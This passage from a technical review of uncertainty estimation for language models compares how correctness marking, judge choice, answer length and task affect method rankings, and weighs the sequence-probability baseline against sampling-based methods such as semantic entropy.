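- Both marks are wrong, with probability p². The pair then counts backwards, so the score succeeds with probability 1 − A.
- One mark is wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p). The two answers are then both right or both wrong in reality, and the score succeeds half the time.

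Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the marks are wrong at random, a method with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.78, and one with 0.75 scores 0.70. The lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, but the order stays the same. Random errors can therefore make a good method harder to identify, but on a large dataset they can't make a useless one look good, because its AUROC stays at 0.5.

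The shrinkage is worse when either right or wrong answers are rare. If 90% of the answers are right and the function again flips 10% of the marks, half of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the 0.85 falls to about 0.67. Such datasets are common. In the tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, for example, instruction-tuned models answered 92% to 96% of the SQuAD questions correctly.

### When the score and the marker share a bias

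Errors that depend on the answer do more damage, because they can help one method and hurt another. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, provides a simple example. Its usual form, F1, combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29. This correct answer counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.5 but right at 0.1, and researchers have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1. Sequence probability also tends to give longer answers a higher uncertainty, so at the 0.5 threshold it gets credit for detecting an error the model never made, while perplexity gets less or none.

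Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested whether this happens in practice. They marked the answers of four models on four question-answering datasets with seven correctness functions, and compared eight uncertainty methods under each. The ranking changed with the function, most of all for sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes. As a control, they also used answer length as an uncertainty score. Length was competitive with the real methods when the marking relied on word overlap or on the similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but it came last when language models did the marking.

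Santilli and colleagues had four people each judge 450 answers to find out which marking to trust. Two functions matched their judgments best: Qwen2.5 72B, prompted to compare each answer with the reference, and AlignScore. ROUGE-L recall came next. It does not factor in the length of the answer, but a model can score well on it by listing several candidates along with the right one. The ranking of the methods was fairly stable across these three functions. Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may have inflated sequence probability's high rank in the first LM-Polygraph paper (2023), which marked answers with ROUGE-L and an embedding measure.

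The case for AlignScore is less settled than this suggests. In tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, AlignScore ranked the methods differently from every other function, though they used a small version with default settings and suspect that adjusting it would help. The disagreement matters for the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, which relied heavily on AlignScore.

Answer length can be a real sign of error. Length still predicted hallucination in the RAGTruth outputs, which people marked. A long summary has more places to go wrong, and a model may produce a longer answer when it lacks the correct one. The problem arises when the marker penalizes correct answers for being long.

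A language model used as a judge can share other biases with an uncertainty score. If the same model judges the answers and computes the uncertainty, its mistakes will affect both the correctness labels and the scores, which may make the method look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that writing style may influence both judges and verbalized confidence. A correctness function's biases can affect probes twice, because it labels both their training data and their test answers. To guard against this, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* labels the training set with Qwen2.5 32B and the test set with Llama 3.1 70B.

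### Choosing a favourable marker

Ielanskyi and colleagues asked how much a researcher could gain by picking the correctness function that suits a method. They tested open models from the Llama 3, Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5 and Falcon Mamba families, with up to 70 billion parameters. On CoQA and SQuAD, the rankings of the uncertainty methods fell largely into two groups, one produced by model judges and the other by most word-overlap metrics.

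Two of the metrics, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, gave strange results because most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts matching runs of up to four words. The standard software returns zero whenever the answer or the reference is shorter than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU, so an answer of "Paris" can score zero even when it matches the reference exactly.

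The main experiment counted how often each method finished in the top three on the question-answering datasets. The reference column marks answers by averaging the judgments of several models. The other column uses whichever correctness function and settings gave each method its best result.

| Method | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL (sequence probability) | 0.375 | 0.688 |
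| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Answer length alone | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| SentenceSAR (the multi-sample part of SAR) | 0.438 | 0.556 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| P(True) | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

A researcher could thus make perplexity reach the top three seldom or almost half the time by changing only how the answers are marked, while keeping the same answers and uncertainty scores. The choice of marking can also make token counting look better than most published methods do under the averaged judges.

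These figures are upper limits on how much the marking distorts the rankings, because picking the best of several noisy results raises the frequency even if no marker favours any method. The reference frequencies are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 combinations of dataset and model, so a single changed result would move a frequency by about 0.06. Answer length reaches the top three in almost a third of cases under averaged judges, but it came last in the study by Santilli and colleagues, which used different models and a different set of competing methods.

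### Averaged judges, exact tasks and Elo ratings

As a first remedy, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing AUROC separately for each of several judges and averaging the results. The judges differ in model, prompt and random sampling. With one judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many of the leads that papers report. Averaging over four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Judging is cheap because the judge writes only "yes" or "no". The whole set of experiments cost about $40.

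However, the halving follows from averaging four independent draws and does not show that the average is closer to the truth. If all the judges make the same mistake, averaging does not remove it. The dataset also contains mistakes. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. One question reads only "A Tale of Two Cities?". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", and a third, about kinds of wild cat, has the reference answer "(Wild) at".

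The second remedy is to use tasks that can be marked exactly. BigCodeBench contains Python problems that come with tests, and COLLIE requires text that obeys constraints a program can check. On COLLIE, most judges failed to reproduce the ranking that exact marking gave. A text can satisfy every constraint and have nothing in common with the reference, and only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, marked such texts reliably.

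Other tests avoid marking answers. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for questions that have no answer. Another shuffles some of the words in a passage and checks whether uncertainty rises with the share of words displaced. Both are objective, but neither measures whether a given answer is wrong.

To combine all these results, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Every method starts at 1,000 points. In each round the program draws one experiment and two methods at random, and the method with the higher AUROC wins points from the other. After 100,000 rounds the ratings have settled. They translate into odds:

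chance that method 1 beats method 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating 2 − rating 1)/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points means a method wins about ten times out of eleven, and a lead of 100 means it wins 64% of the time. Unlike average ranks, Elo ratings can also compare methods tested on only partly overlapping sets of tasks. But a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2, and biased marking still gives wins to the wrong method.

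The ranking of methods changes between groups of tasks, and no method ranks first on all of them. G-NLL does well on code, as does EigenScore, which measures how widely the model's activations spread over several sampled answers. Simple methods are competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering. P(True) does not excel at any task. Perplexity is above average on instruction-tuned models but is not the first choice for any task. Every method does poorly on base models, where a random score used as a control gets a high rating.

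Weighting tokens by their importance, as TokenSAR does, hurt more often than it helped. Ielanskyi and colleagues also conclude that correcting for length hurts everywhere except in the shuffling test. Their top-three counts support this when G-NLL is compared with perplexity, but not for semantic entropy, where the length-normalized version reached the top three in 56.2% of cases and the plain version in 12.5%. The team includes all three researchers who proposed G-NLL.

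### Stable under a new judge, unstable across tasks

Agnimo and colleagues re-marked the outputs for their three judge-marked tasks with Qwen2.5 72B in place of Llama 3.1 70B. In all nine combinations of task and model, the AUROC rankings of methods under the two judges correlated at between 0.906 and 0.995. On Mistral 7B's long answers, the judges agreed on only 72% of the right-or-wrong marks and their quality scores correlated at just 0.43, yet the rankings still matched closely. This may be because the extra disagreements were mostly unrelated to the uncertainty scores, which is the harmless case in the formula above. Agnimo and colleagues instead attribute the stability to the judges putting the answers in a similar order of quality, which they did for the Llama 2 answers (correlations of 0.93 and 0.94) but not for Mistral's.

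A high correlation over some 45 methods mostly reflects the wide gap between good and bad ones, and it can hide reversals between close competitors. On LongWiki, each answer gets a quality between 0 and 1, and answers below a threshold count as errors. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changed the AUROCs as follows:

| Model | Threshold | Answers that pass | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy |
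|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 | 516 | 0.559 | 0.509 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7 | 127 | 0.660 | 0.582 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 270 | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.7 | 26 | 0.566 | 0.678 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 212 | 0.522 | 0.530 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 30 | 0.466 | 0.421 |

The winner changes with the threshold on two of the three models. With only 26 or 30 passing answers, chance could account for much of this, but readers of a paper that reported only one threshold couldn't tell that the winner changes at all.

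Redefining the error can reverse a ranking. The RAGTruth annotators distinguished statements that conflict with the source from statements that have no basis in it. When a single such statement makes an output wrong, the two kinds of error give similar method rankings, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.93. When quality instead depends on the share of tokens affected, the two PRR rankings correlate negatively (−0.12 to −0.56), and their top fives have no method in common. Part of this disagreement comes from PRR, because ranking the methods by their direct correlation with the share of affected tokens gives rankings that correlate positively (0.18 to 0.72).

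Changing the task affects the ranking of methods more than changing the judge does. Agnimo and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree on half the pairs.

| What stays the same | What changes | Mean τ | Pairs in the same order |
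|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Task | 0.09 to 0.13 | about 55% |
| LongWiki | Model | 0.71 | 86% |
| PreciseWikiQA | Model | 0.66 | 83% |
| RAGTruth | Model | 0.34 | 67% |
| NonExistentRefusal | Model | 0.30 | 65% |

If one method beats another on one task, it is therefore only slightly more likely than chance to do so on a different task. Each task also has its own marking rule, so the first row mixes the effect of the task with that of the marking. The other rows come from three small models of similar age, and agreement with a much larger or newer model could be lower.

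The results are uneven. The token count, for example, finished in the top three in 3 of the 12 combinations of task and model, but its average rank was only 21. Its AUROC on questions about invented things was 0.87 for Llama 2 13B but 0.57 for Llama 2 7B.

Many of the methods in these rankings are also closely related. Agnimo and colleagues found three groups among the seven methods with the highest average AUROC. The first contains sequence probability, CCP and CocoaMSP, with a looser link to SentenceSAR. The second contains the token count and AttentionScore, which have a correlation of 0.61, possibly because AttentionScore adds up a contribution from every token. Eccentricity, which is computed from contradictions between samples, is in a group by itself. A marker biased towards short answers could therefore raise the AUROC of several leading methods at once, and their joint success would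 look like independent confirmation.

### Which benchmark claims survive

Claims that a method fails depend least on how answers are marked. Density methods, for example, do poorly whether humans or model judges do the marking. Large leads on short factual questions also tend to remain when one capable judge is replaced by another. In a small check, with one person comparing 50 pairs of answers per dataset, Stacey and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, AlignScore and a model judge were all adequate for short answers, but that long answers were much harder to mark.

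Small leads may not survive a change of judge. In the study by Hobelsberger and colleagues, CoCoA's lead of about 0.01 over sequence probability is a quarter of the largest standard deviation that changing the judge produced for a single method. Some of that variation would affect both methods equally and cancel out, but a lead this small needs a second judge before it counts as a finding. Comparisons between sequence probability and perplexity need re-marking if the answers were marked by word overlap, because the two methods differ in how they treat length. The least secure claims are those that name one best method for all tasks or rank methods on long texts at a single threshold.

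## The single-probability baseline: theory and head-to-head tests

Sequence probability ranked at or near the top for short answers in every broad benchmark, although it uses only the answer the model has already written. Aichberger and colleagues offer an explanation by deriving the score from the theory of forecasting. They then compare it, in the form of G-NLL, with entropy measures that need ten sampled answers per question.

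### From a scoring rule to one probability

A scoring rule grades a probabilistic forecast against what then happens. Here, lower scores are better. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Aichberger and colleagues turn such rules into uncertainty measures in four steps:

1. Draw answers from the model in use.
2. Score the true model's distribution on each answer. Nobody knows the true model, so the theory averages over all models that the training data could support, weighted by their plausibility.
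3. Split the expected score into two parts. The aleatoric part is the expected score of the model's distribution on its own answers, which reflects how widely it spreads its probability. The epistemic part is the extra penalty for disagreement between this model and the plausible alternatives.
4. Drop the epistemic part, as most earlier work does, because estimating it would mean averaging over every possible setting of billions of parameters.

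What remains depends on the rule. The logarithmic rule gives an answer y the score −log P(y | x), and the expected value of that score is the entropy over all possible answers. The zero-one rule gives a score of 0 if y is the model's most probable answer and 1 otherwise. Its expected value is the chance of drawing any other answer:

uncertainty = 1 − P(y* | x)

Here y* is the most probable answer. In practice, Aichberger and colleagues use −log P(y* | x), which avoids rounding problems with very small numbers. In the earlier example with "Paris" (0.5), "Rome" (0.4) and "London" (0.1), the entropy is 0.94 and the zero-one uncertainty is 0.5.

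This derivation gives sequence probability, previously a rule of thumb, the same kind of theoretical justification as entropy. It doesn't show that sequence probability predicts errors better. Both measures omit epistemic uncertainty, the part due to missing knowledge. The zero-one measure also ignores meaning. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the uncertainty is still 0.5, whereas applying the zero-one rule to groups of answers with the same meaning would give 0.1. Forming those groups requires several samples, which removes the computational advantage, and Aichberger and colleagues left this variant for later work.

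Unlike entropy, the zero-one measure describes a particular answer, which is an advantage because most experiments test whether a particular answer is right.

### Why greedy decoding comes close

G-NLL uses greedy decoding because no system can check every possible answer, but greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.55 or B with probability 0.45, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces an answer with probability 0.28, although the most probable answer starts with B and has probability 0.41.

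Aichberger and colleagues simulated models with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and four-token answers, so that they could check all 160,000 possible sequences. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum sequence probability, while entropy estimates still varied widely after several samples. To imitate real models, the simulated ones put most of their probability on two tokens at each position, and the result depends on how accurate that imitation is.

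A calculation supports the simulation. Let P be the total probability of all answers whose log-probability is within ε of the best one, R the range of log-probabilities across answers, and δ the accepted chance of failure. When the samples come straight from the model, these numbers of samples are enough to get within ε of the true value:

for the most probable answer: N ≥ (1/P) × log(1/δ)

for the entropy: N ≥ (R²/2ε²) × log(2/δ)

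With P = 0.3, R = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives 10 samples and the second about 740. Both formulas cover the worst case, so ten samples often estimate entropy better than the second formula guarantees. Even a precise entropy estimate may not predict errors well.

In practice, too, how well the probability predicts errors depends on which answer it is taken from. On TriviaQA, the probability of one randomly sampled answer predicted errors significantly worse than that of the greedy answer. A random sample may be an improbable answer even when the model gives another a much higher probability. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and so finds more probable ones, improved the result slightly on TriviaQA. It brought no gain across all datasets, where the average AUROC was 0.709 with five beams and 0.721 with greedy decoding, though the marked answers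 also differed between the two runs.

### When the length penalty helps

Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a sequence probability of 0.73, and thirty such tokens give 0.04, but the perplexity is 1.11 in both cases. Sequence probability is more informative when any other token would make the answer wrong, as in a long number. The chance of getting all thirty tokens right is then far lower than for three, and perplexity doesn't reflect this. In a sentence, the other 10% at each token may be spread over equally good wordings. The thirty-token answer can then be as likely to be correct as the short one, even though its sequence probability makes it look almost certainly wrong.

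Perplexity has its own weakness, because averaging over tokens dilutes uncertainty concentrated in one of them. Suppose the key token of an answer has a probability of 0.4 and every other token has 0.99. Extending the answer from three tokens to ten lowers the sequence probability only from 0.39 to 0.37, but perplexity falls from 1.37 to 1.11, which would wrongly indicate that the model had become more certain of the fact.

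Aichberger and colleagues believe that this dilution explains their results. They asked for the answer to each question both as a short phrase and as a full sentence. Dividing by length lowered the AUROC of the greedy answer's score, averaged over their models, from 0.773 to 0.764 for phrases and from 0.617 to 0.547 for sentences. The correction did more harm on the longer answers, although one might expect it to help most there.

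Sampling several answers does not avoid the length problem. *SeSE* (2025), which proposes another multi-sample method, points out that negative log-probability grows in proportion to length, so long samples contribute disproportionately to an entropy estimate.

### One answer against ten

In their main experiment, Aichberger and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which has a different architecture from Llama. The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP (elementary mathematics) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google). The researchers graded short answers both by word overlap and with Llama 3.1 70B as judge, and graded sentence-length answers only with the judge. Every entropy measure used ten samples at a temperature tuned for each dataset, while G-NLL has no settings to tune.

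These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models and three datasets:

| Score | Short, word overlap | Short, judge | Sentences, judge | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.826 | 0.720 | 0.617 | 0.721 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.707 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.808 | 0.709 | 0.591 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.795 | 0.701 | 0.574 | 0.690 |

G-NLL had the best score in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer form and marking, and its lead over the best sampling method was statistically significant in five of them. The average lead was small, and it shrank for short answers when a judge marked them. If a system rejected the least certain fifth of the answers, accuracy on the rest would be 72.9% with G-NLL and 72.0% with the best entropy measure.

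Three of the single-probability baseline's five losses were on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the largest chat model in the test. On that model, a form of semantic entropy scored higher for short answers under both kinds of marking (0.799 to 0.792 and 0.709 to 0.699) and led by more on sentences (0.600 to 0.562).

The comparison also included only entropy measures, not DegMat, EigV or SAR. It therefore shows that a single probability can match semantic entropy, but not whether it matches the best consistency methods.

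### The cost of the extra answers

G-NLL needs no extra generation if the user will be shown the greedy answer. Semantic entropy with ten samples needs ten more answers, and grouping them can take up to 90 runs of the NLI model, because each of the 45 pairs is compared in both directions. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't remove the computation.

*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports token counts in the same ratio. With Qwen3.5 4B on CoQA, methods based on one answer used about 19 tokens per question, and semantic entropy used 196. On emrQA, which contains questions about medical records, they used 43 and 430.

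Estimating uncertainty may not require even one full answer. Zhu and colleagues propose Logit Magnitude, which uses the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities and can stop before the answer is complete. On CoQA, stopping early cut the average output from 19.4 tokens to 16.3 and left AUROC almost unchanged (0.791 instead of 0.793). The early-stopped score did much better than semantic entropy on the same model on emrQA (0.770 to 0.667) and slightly worse on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles (0.750 to 0.761).

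### Tests by other groups

Stacey and colleagues had no stake in G-NLL. They needed a strong unsupervised score to compare with their probes, and tested nine candidates on three datasets with answers averaging about two words. These are the mean PRRs for six of them:

| Score | Several samples? | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | No | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SentenceSAR | Yes | 0.58 | 0.62 |
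| DegMat | Yes | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| EigV | Yes | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Sequence probability has the best average over the two models, but only slightly. On Llama, it ties with DegMat and EigV and trails SentenceSAR. The test still supports the baseline, because the other leading scores need several samples. On answers averaging 37 words, sequence probability did no better than chance.

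Perplexity's low average comes almost entirely from SciQ, a set of science questions, where its PRR was about 0.2 on both models, compared with about 0.6 for sequence probability. The two methods had similar scores on CoQA and TriviaQA. Dilution may also explain the gap on SciQ. A scientific term often takes several tokens, and once a model has written the first, the rest are nearly certain. Averaging over them hides the uncertainty about which term to write.

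The clearest evidence against the baseline comes from small Llama models. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 1B, Ou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for sequence probability and 0.80 for SelfCheckGPT, which compares the answer with several sampled ones and treats disagreement as uncertainty. The gap was larger with Llama 3.2 3B (0.60 and 0.83). But with Qwen3 4B, sequence probability did better on TriviaQA, scoring 0.85 to SelfCheckGPT's 0.74. It also scored slightly higher in mathematics and code with Llama 3.2 1B, though those figures have margins of error of four to six points.

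Long outputs may have lowered the TriviaQA figure. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the ECE and Brier score of sequence probability both round to 0.29. Perplexity barely improved on the TriviaQA figure (0.63), which fits this explanation because dividing by length does not remove the extra text, and the few tokens that contain the answer still have little influence on the average. If long outputs are the cause, SelfCheckGPT's lead would be real for this setup but weak evidence about models that reply with the answer alone.

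### Several probabilities instead of one

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, argue that the top answer alone is not enough. Their score, PRO (for "probability only"), uses the K most probable of ten generated answers, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_K:

PRO = −log p_K − Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / p_K)

The formula comes from a lower bound on the entropy. Any answer outside the top K has a probability of at most p_K, so it adds at least −log p_K to the entropy per unit of probability. With K = 1, PRO is the negative log-probability of the top answer. For the model that gives Paris a probability of 0.5, Rome 0.4 and London 0.1, PRO is 0.69 with one answer, 0.80 with two and 0.94, the exact entropy, with all three. For each question, K is the number of answers with a probability of at least a threshold α.

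Nguyen and colleagues tested PRO with Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 2 13B, and Falcon 11B and 40B on TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions. PRO beat the single-answer score in 12 of the 15 model-dataset pairs and tied in the other three, with an average AUROC of 0.739 against 0.715. About two thirds of the total gain came from Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, where AUROC rose from 0.684 to 0.802, and on SciQ, where it rose from 0.600 to 0.716. The average gain over the other 13 pairs was 0.009.

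Unlike the single-answer score, PRO was tuned on questions with known answers. The researchers used about 100 of them to choose its threshold α separately for each setting, and the chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. Without the threshold, including more answers could lower performance. On TriviaQA with Gemma 2B, using all ten answers lowered AUROC from 0.806 to 0.788. With Llama 2 13B, however, adding only the second answer raised it from 0.684 to 0.795, so the gain on that model does not depend on careful tuning.

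It is less clear that a better entropy estimate explains the gain. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the sixth president of the United States, the ten generated answers include "John Quincy Adams" three times, each with a probability of 0.455. These must be repeats of the same sequence, since the probabilities of three different sequences can't add up to more than 1. The published PRO of 0.40 counts all three, which breaks the assumption behind the lower bound. Counting the answer once gives 1.36. The repeats make a correct answer look more certain, much as agreement between samples does in a consistency method, and part of PRO's advantage may come from this.

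In the same experiment, the single-answer score averaged higher than DegMat (0.695) and semantic entropy (0.618). The semantic entropy figure is probably too low, because the samples came from a form of beam search, while the method assumes random draws from the model.

### A baseline that papers left out

Aichberger and colleagues list papers that overlooked single-answer scores as baselines, including those that introduced semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and SAR. Other papers included only a length-normalized version, and some did not specify how they obtained the answer whose probability they used.

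A published gain over another method may not be a gain over the single-probability baseline. In the G-NLL experiment, length-normalized semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.677 for ordinary predictive entropy. A paper comparing only those two methods would show an improvement, but the probability of the greedy answer reached 0.721 with a fraction of the computation.

Researchers may have omitted this baseline for several reasons. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that it lacked a theoretical justification and that there was no agreement on how to compute it. Researchers who started from entropy would naturally have compared their methods with predictive entropy. The raw product of token probabilities also penalizes longer outputs, which gave it a bad reputation and made perplexity look fairer. Token probabilities may also have seemed irrelevant to methods designed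 for models that return only text, even when the experiments used open models.

Some studies still omit strong baselines. Stacey and colleagues found that 46% of the probe papers they surveyed lacked strong unsupervised baselines. Zhu and colleagues cite the G-NLL paper but list it among works on length-normalized measures, and they do not include plain sequence probability in their main comparison. *LProp* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language-model agents, does include the unnormalized score alongside predictive and semantic entropy.

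### Where one answer is enough

The evidence for the baseline is strongest when the output is only an answer of a few words and the aim is to predict whether that particular answer is right. The score should be the product of the greedy answer's token probabilities, without division by length. Under these conditions, the baseline has matched or beaten semantic entropy on most of the models tested, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters. It has roughly tied with the best consistency methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but clearly lost to SelfCheckGPT on the small Llama 3.2 models and to PRO on Llama 2 13B.

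Longer outputs weaken the baseline, but they can also weaken semantic entropy. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that newer models tend to write longer responses than older ones, and that longer responses fall into more groups of meaning. If each of ten samples ends up in its own group, discrete semantic entropy equals log 10, or 2.30, so every such question gets the same score and the method can't rank them. DegMat and EigV avoid this failure because they use degrees of similarity, so two long answers that agree on most points still count as close.

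## Breakdowns by task, answer length and ambiguity

Sequence probability does best on answers of a few words. Vashurin and colleagues measured how the ranking changes as outputs get longer. They pooled the outputs of Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B on all seven of their datasets and sorted them by length into seven groups of about equal size. These are the PRRs within each group, with AlignScore as the grader:

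| Output length in characters | Sequence probability | Perplexity | CCP | Semantic entropy | SAR | Lexical similarity | DegMat (entailment) | DegMat (contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
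| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

For outputs of up to six characters, sequence probability is the best score or within 0.01 of it. For longer outputs, the same is true of DegMat with entailment. Vashurin and colleagues call SAR the most robust across lengths, but DegMat is more robust in their results. It is never more than 0.07 behind the best score in a length group, while SAR is 0.12 behind on the longest outputs.

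Comparing samples does not by itself make a method reliable on longer answers. When DegMat measures similarity by the absence of contradiction, its performance falls with length as steeply as that of sequence probability, perhaps because two long texts can cover different facts without contradicting each other. Lexical similarity still performs well on longer answers, although it only counts shared words. This result is useful evidence because word overlap, unlike entailment, has no obvious link to the grader.

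### Length or task?

The answer-length groups also contain different tasks. Reference answers average 3 to 4 tokens in MMLU, CoQA and TriviaQA, about 30 in the summary and translation sets, and 129 in GSM8k. The shortest group must therefore consist largely of multiple-choice letters, while the long groups mix translations, summaries and worked solutions.

Mixing tasks can raise PRR considerably. Average AlignScore was above 0.8 for the translations and below 0.1 for the summaries, so a score that gave summaries a higher uncertainty than translations would get a high PRR on the mixture, even if it did not separate good translations from bad ones. This probably happened here, since DegMat's PRR is 0.78 on outputs of 139 to 210 characters but only 0.21 to 0.34 on the individual datasets with longer outputs (under AlignScore, or accuracy for GSM8k). Part of the gap may come from the calculation,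 because PRR for the individual datasets is computed only up to 50% rejection.

The length results are therefore most relevant to a system that handles many kinds of request with one threshold. For a system with a single task, the results by dataset are a better guide. These are PRRs averaged over the two models and, for translation, over French and German:

| Score | MMLU | CoQA | TriviaQA | GSM8k | Translation, COMET | Translation, AlignScore | Summaries, AlignScore |
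|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.12 | −0.37 |
| CCP | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| SAR | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
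| DegMat (entailment) | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

### Why the winner changes

On a multiple-choice question, sampling estimates the probability that the model already assigns to the letter it picked. Suppose that probability is 0.9 on one question and 0.97 on another. Sequence probability always separates the two, but a consistency score from ten samples often cannot, because all ten will agree 35% of the time on the first question and 74% of the time on the second.

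If only the model's text output is available, asking the model for its confidence can work better than sampling on this task. For GPT-4o mini, the best verbalized-confidence prompt has a PRR of 0.44 on MMLU, compared with 0.32 for EigV. On TriviaQA, EigV does better, with 0.60 compared with 0.55 for the best such prompt.

Wrong answers can vary more on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. A model that doesn't know where someone was born may name a different town in every sample, but on a multiple-choice question it can only switch between a few letters. Comparing samples can also show that two differently worded answers agree, which you can't tell from the probability of one wording. DegMat leads on both CoQA and TriviaQA, but beats sequence probability by only about 0.05.

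DegMat has its lowest PRR in the table on GSM8k, although this task has by far the longest outputs and length alone would predict that DegMat does best there. Sequence probability scores higher on both models, and CCP, SAR and lexical similarity also do better. Entailment is probably a poor test of whether two worked solutions agree, because they can share nearly every sentence and end in different numbers, or reach the same number by different routes. Among the scores that need little compute, the order depends on the model. Perplexity has a higher PRR than sequence probability on Stable LM (0.43 to 0.35) but a lower one on Mistral (0.31 to 0.47).

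In translation, the best method depends on the quality metric. Under COMET, SAR is best on Stable LM and mean token entropy is best on Mistral. Under AlignScore, DegMat is best on Stable LM and Eccentricity is best on Mistral. A plausible reason is that COMET rates the whole translation, including its wording, and token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording. AlignScore measures only whether the content is supported, so a clumsy but accurate sentence can still get a perfect score.

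Summaries are the worst case for scores based on token probabilities. Sequence probability performed close to random, and mean token entropy performed far worse than random, so rejecting the summaries with the highest entropy removed the better ones. An article can have many acceptable summaries, and the probability of any one partly reflects the choice of what to include. But nearly all the summaries tested were poor, so the result may not apply to a model that summarizes well.

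The choice of grader also strongly affects the results for conditional pointwise mutual information, a score built for summaries. It lowers confidence in tokens that would have been likely even without the article, but only at positions where the model's uncertainty is high. On Stable LM's summaries, its PRR is 0.61 with ROUGE-L as the grader, far above every other score, but only 0.04 with AlignScore. On the translation sets, it is worse than random with both graders.

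### Direct answers, written reasoning and code

Whether the model writes out its reasoning can change how methods rank within a single task. Ou and colleagues compared methods both when the model answers immediately and when it first writes an explanation or a series of steps. They conclude that a method's effectiveness depends on this setting as well as on the task.

When a model writes out its working before giving a number, that number may be almost certain given the preceding lines, so the uncertainty lies in the steps. Sequence probability covers every step, but harmless choices of wording also affect it. Samples can also reach the same answer through incompatible reasoning, which a consistency score will count as disagreement if it compares whole texts and miss if it compares only final answers.

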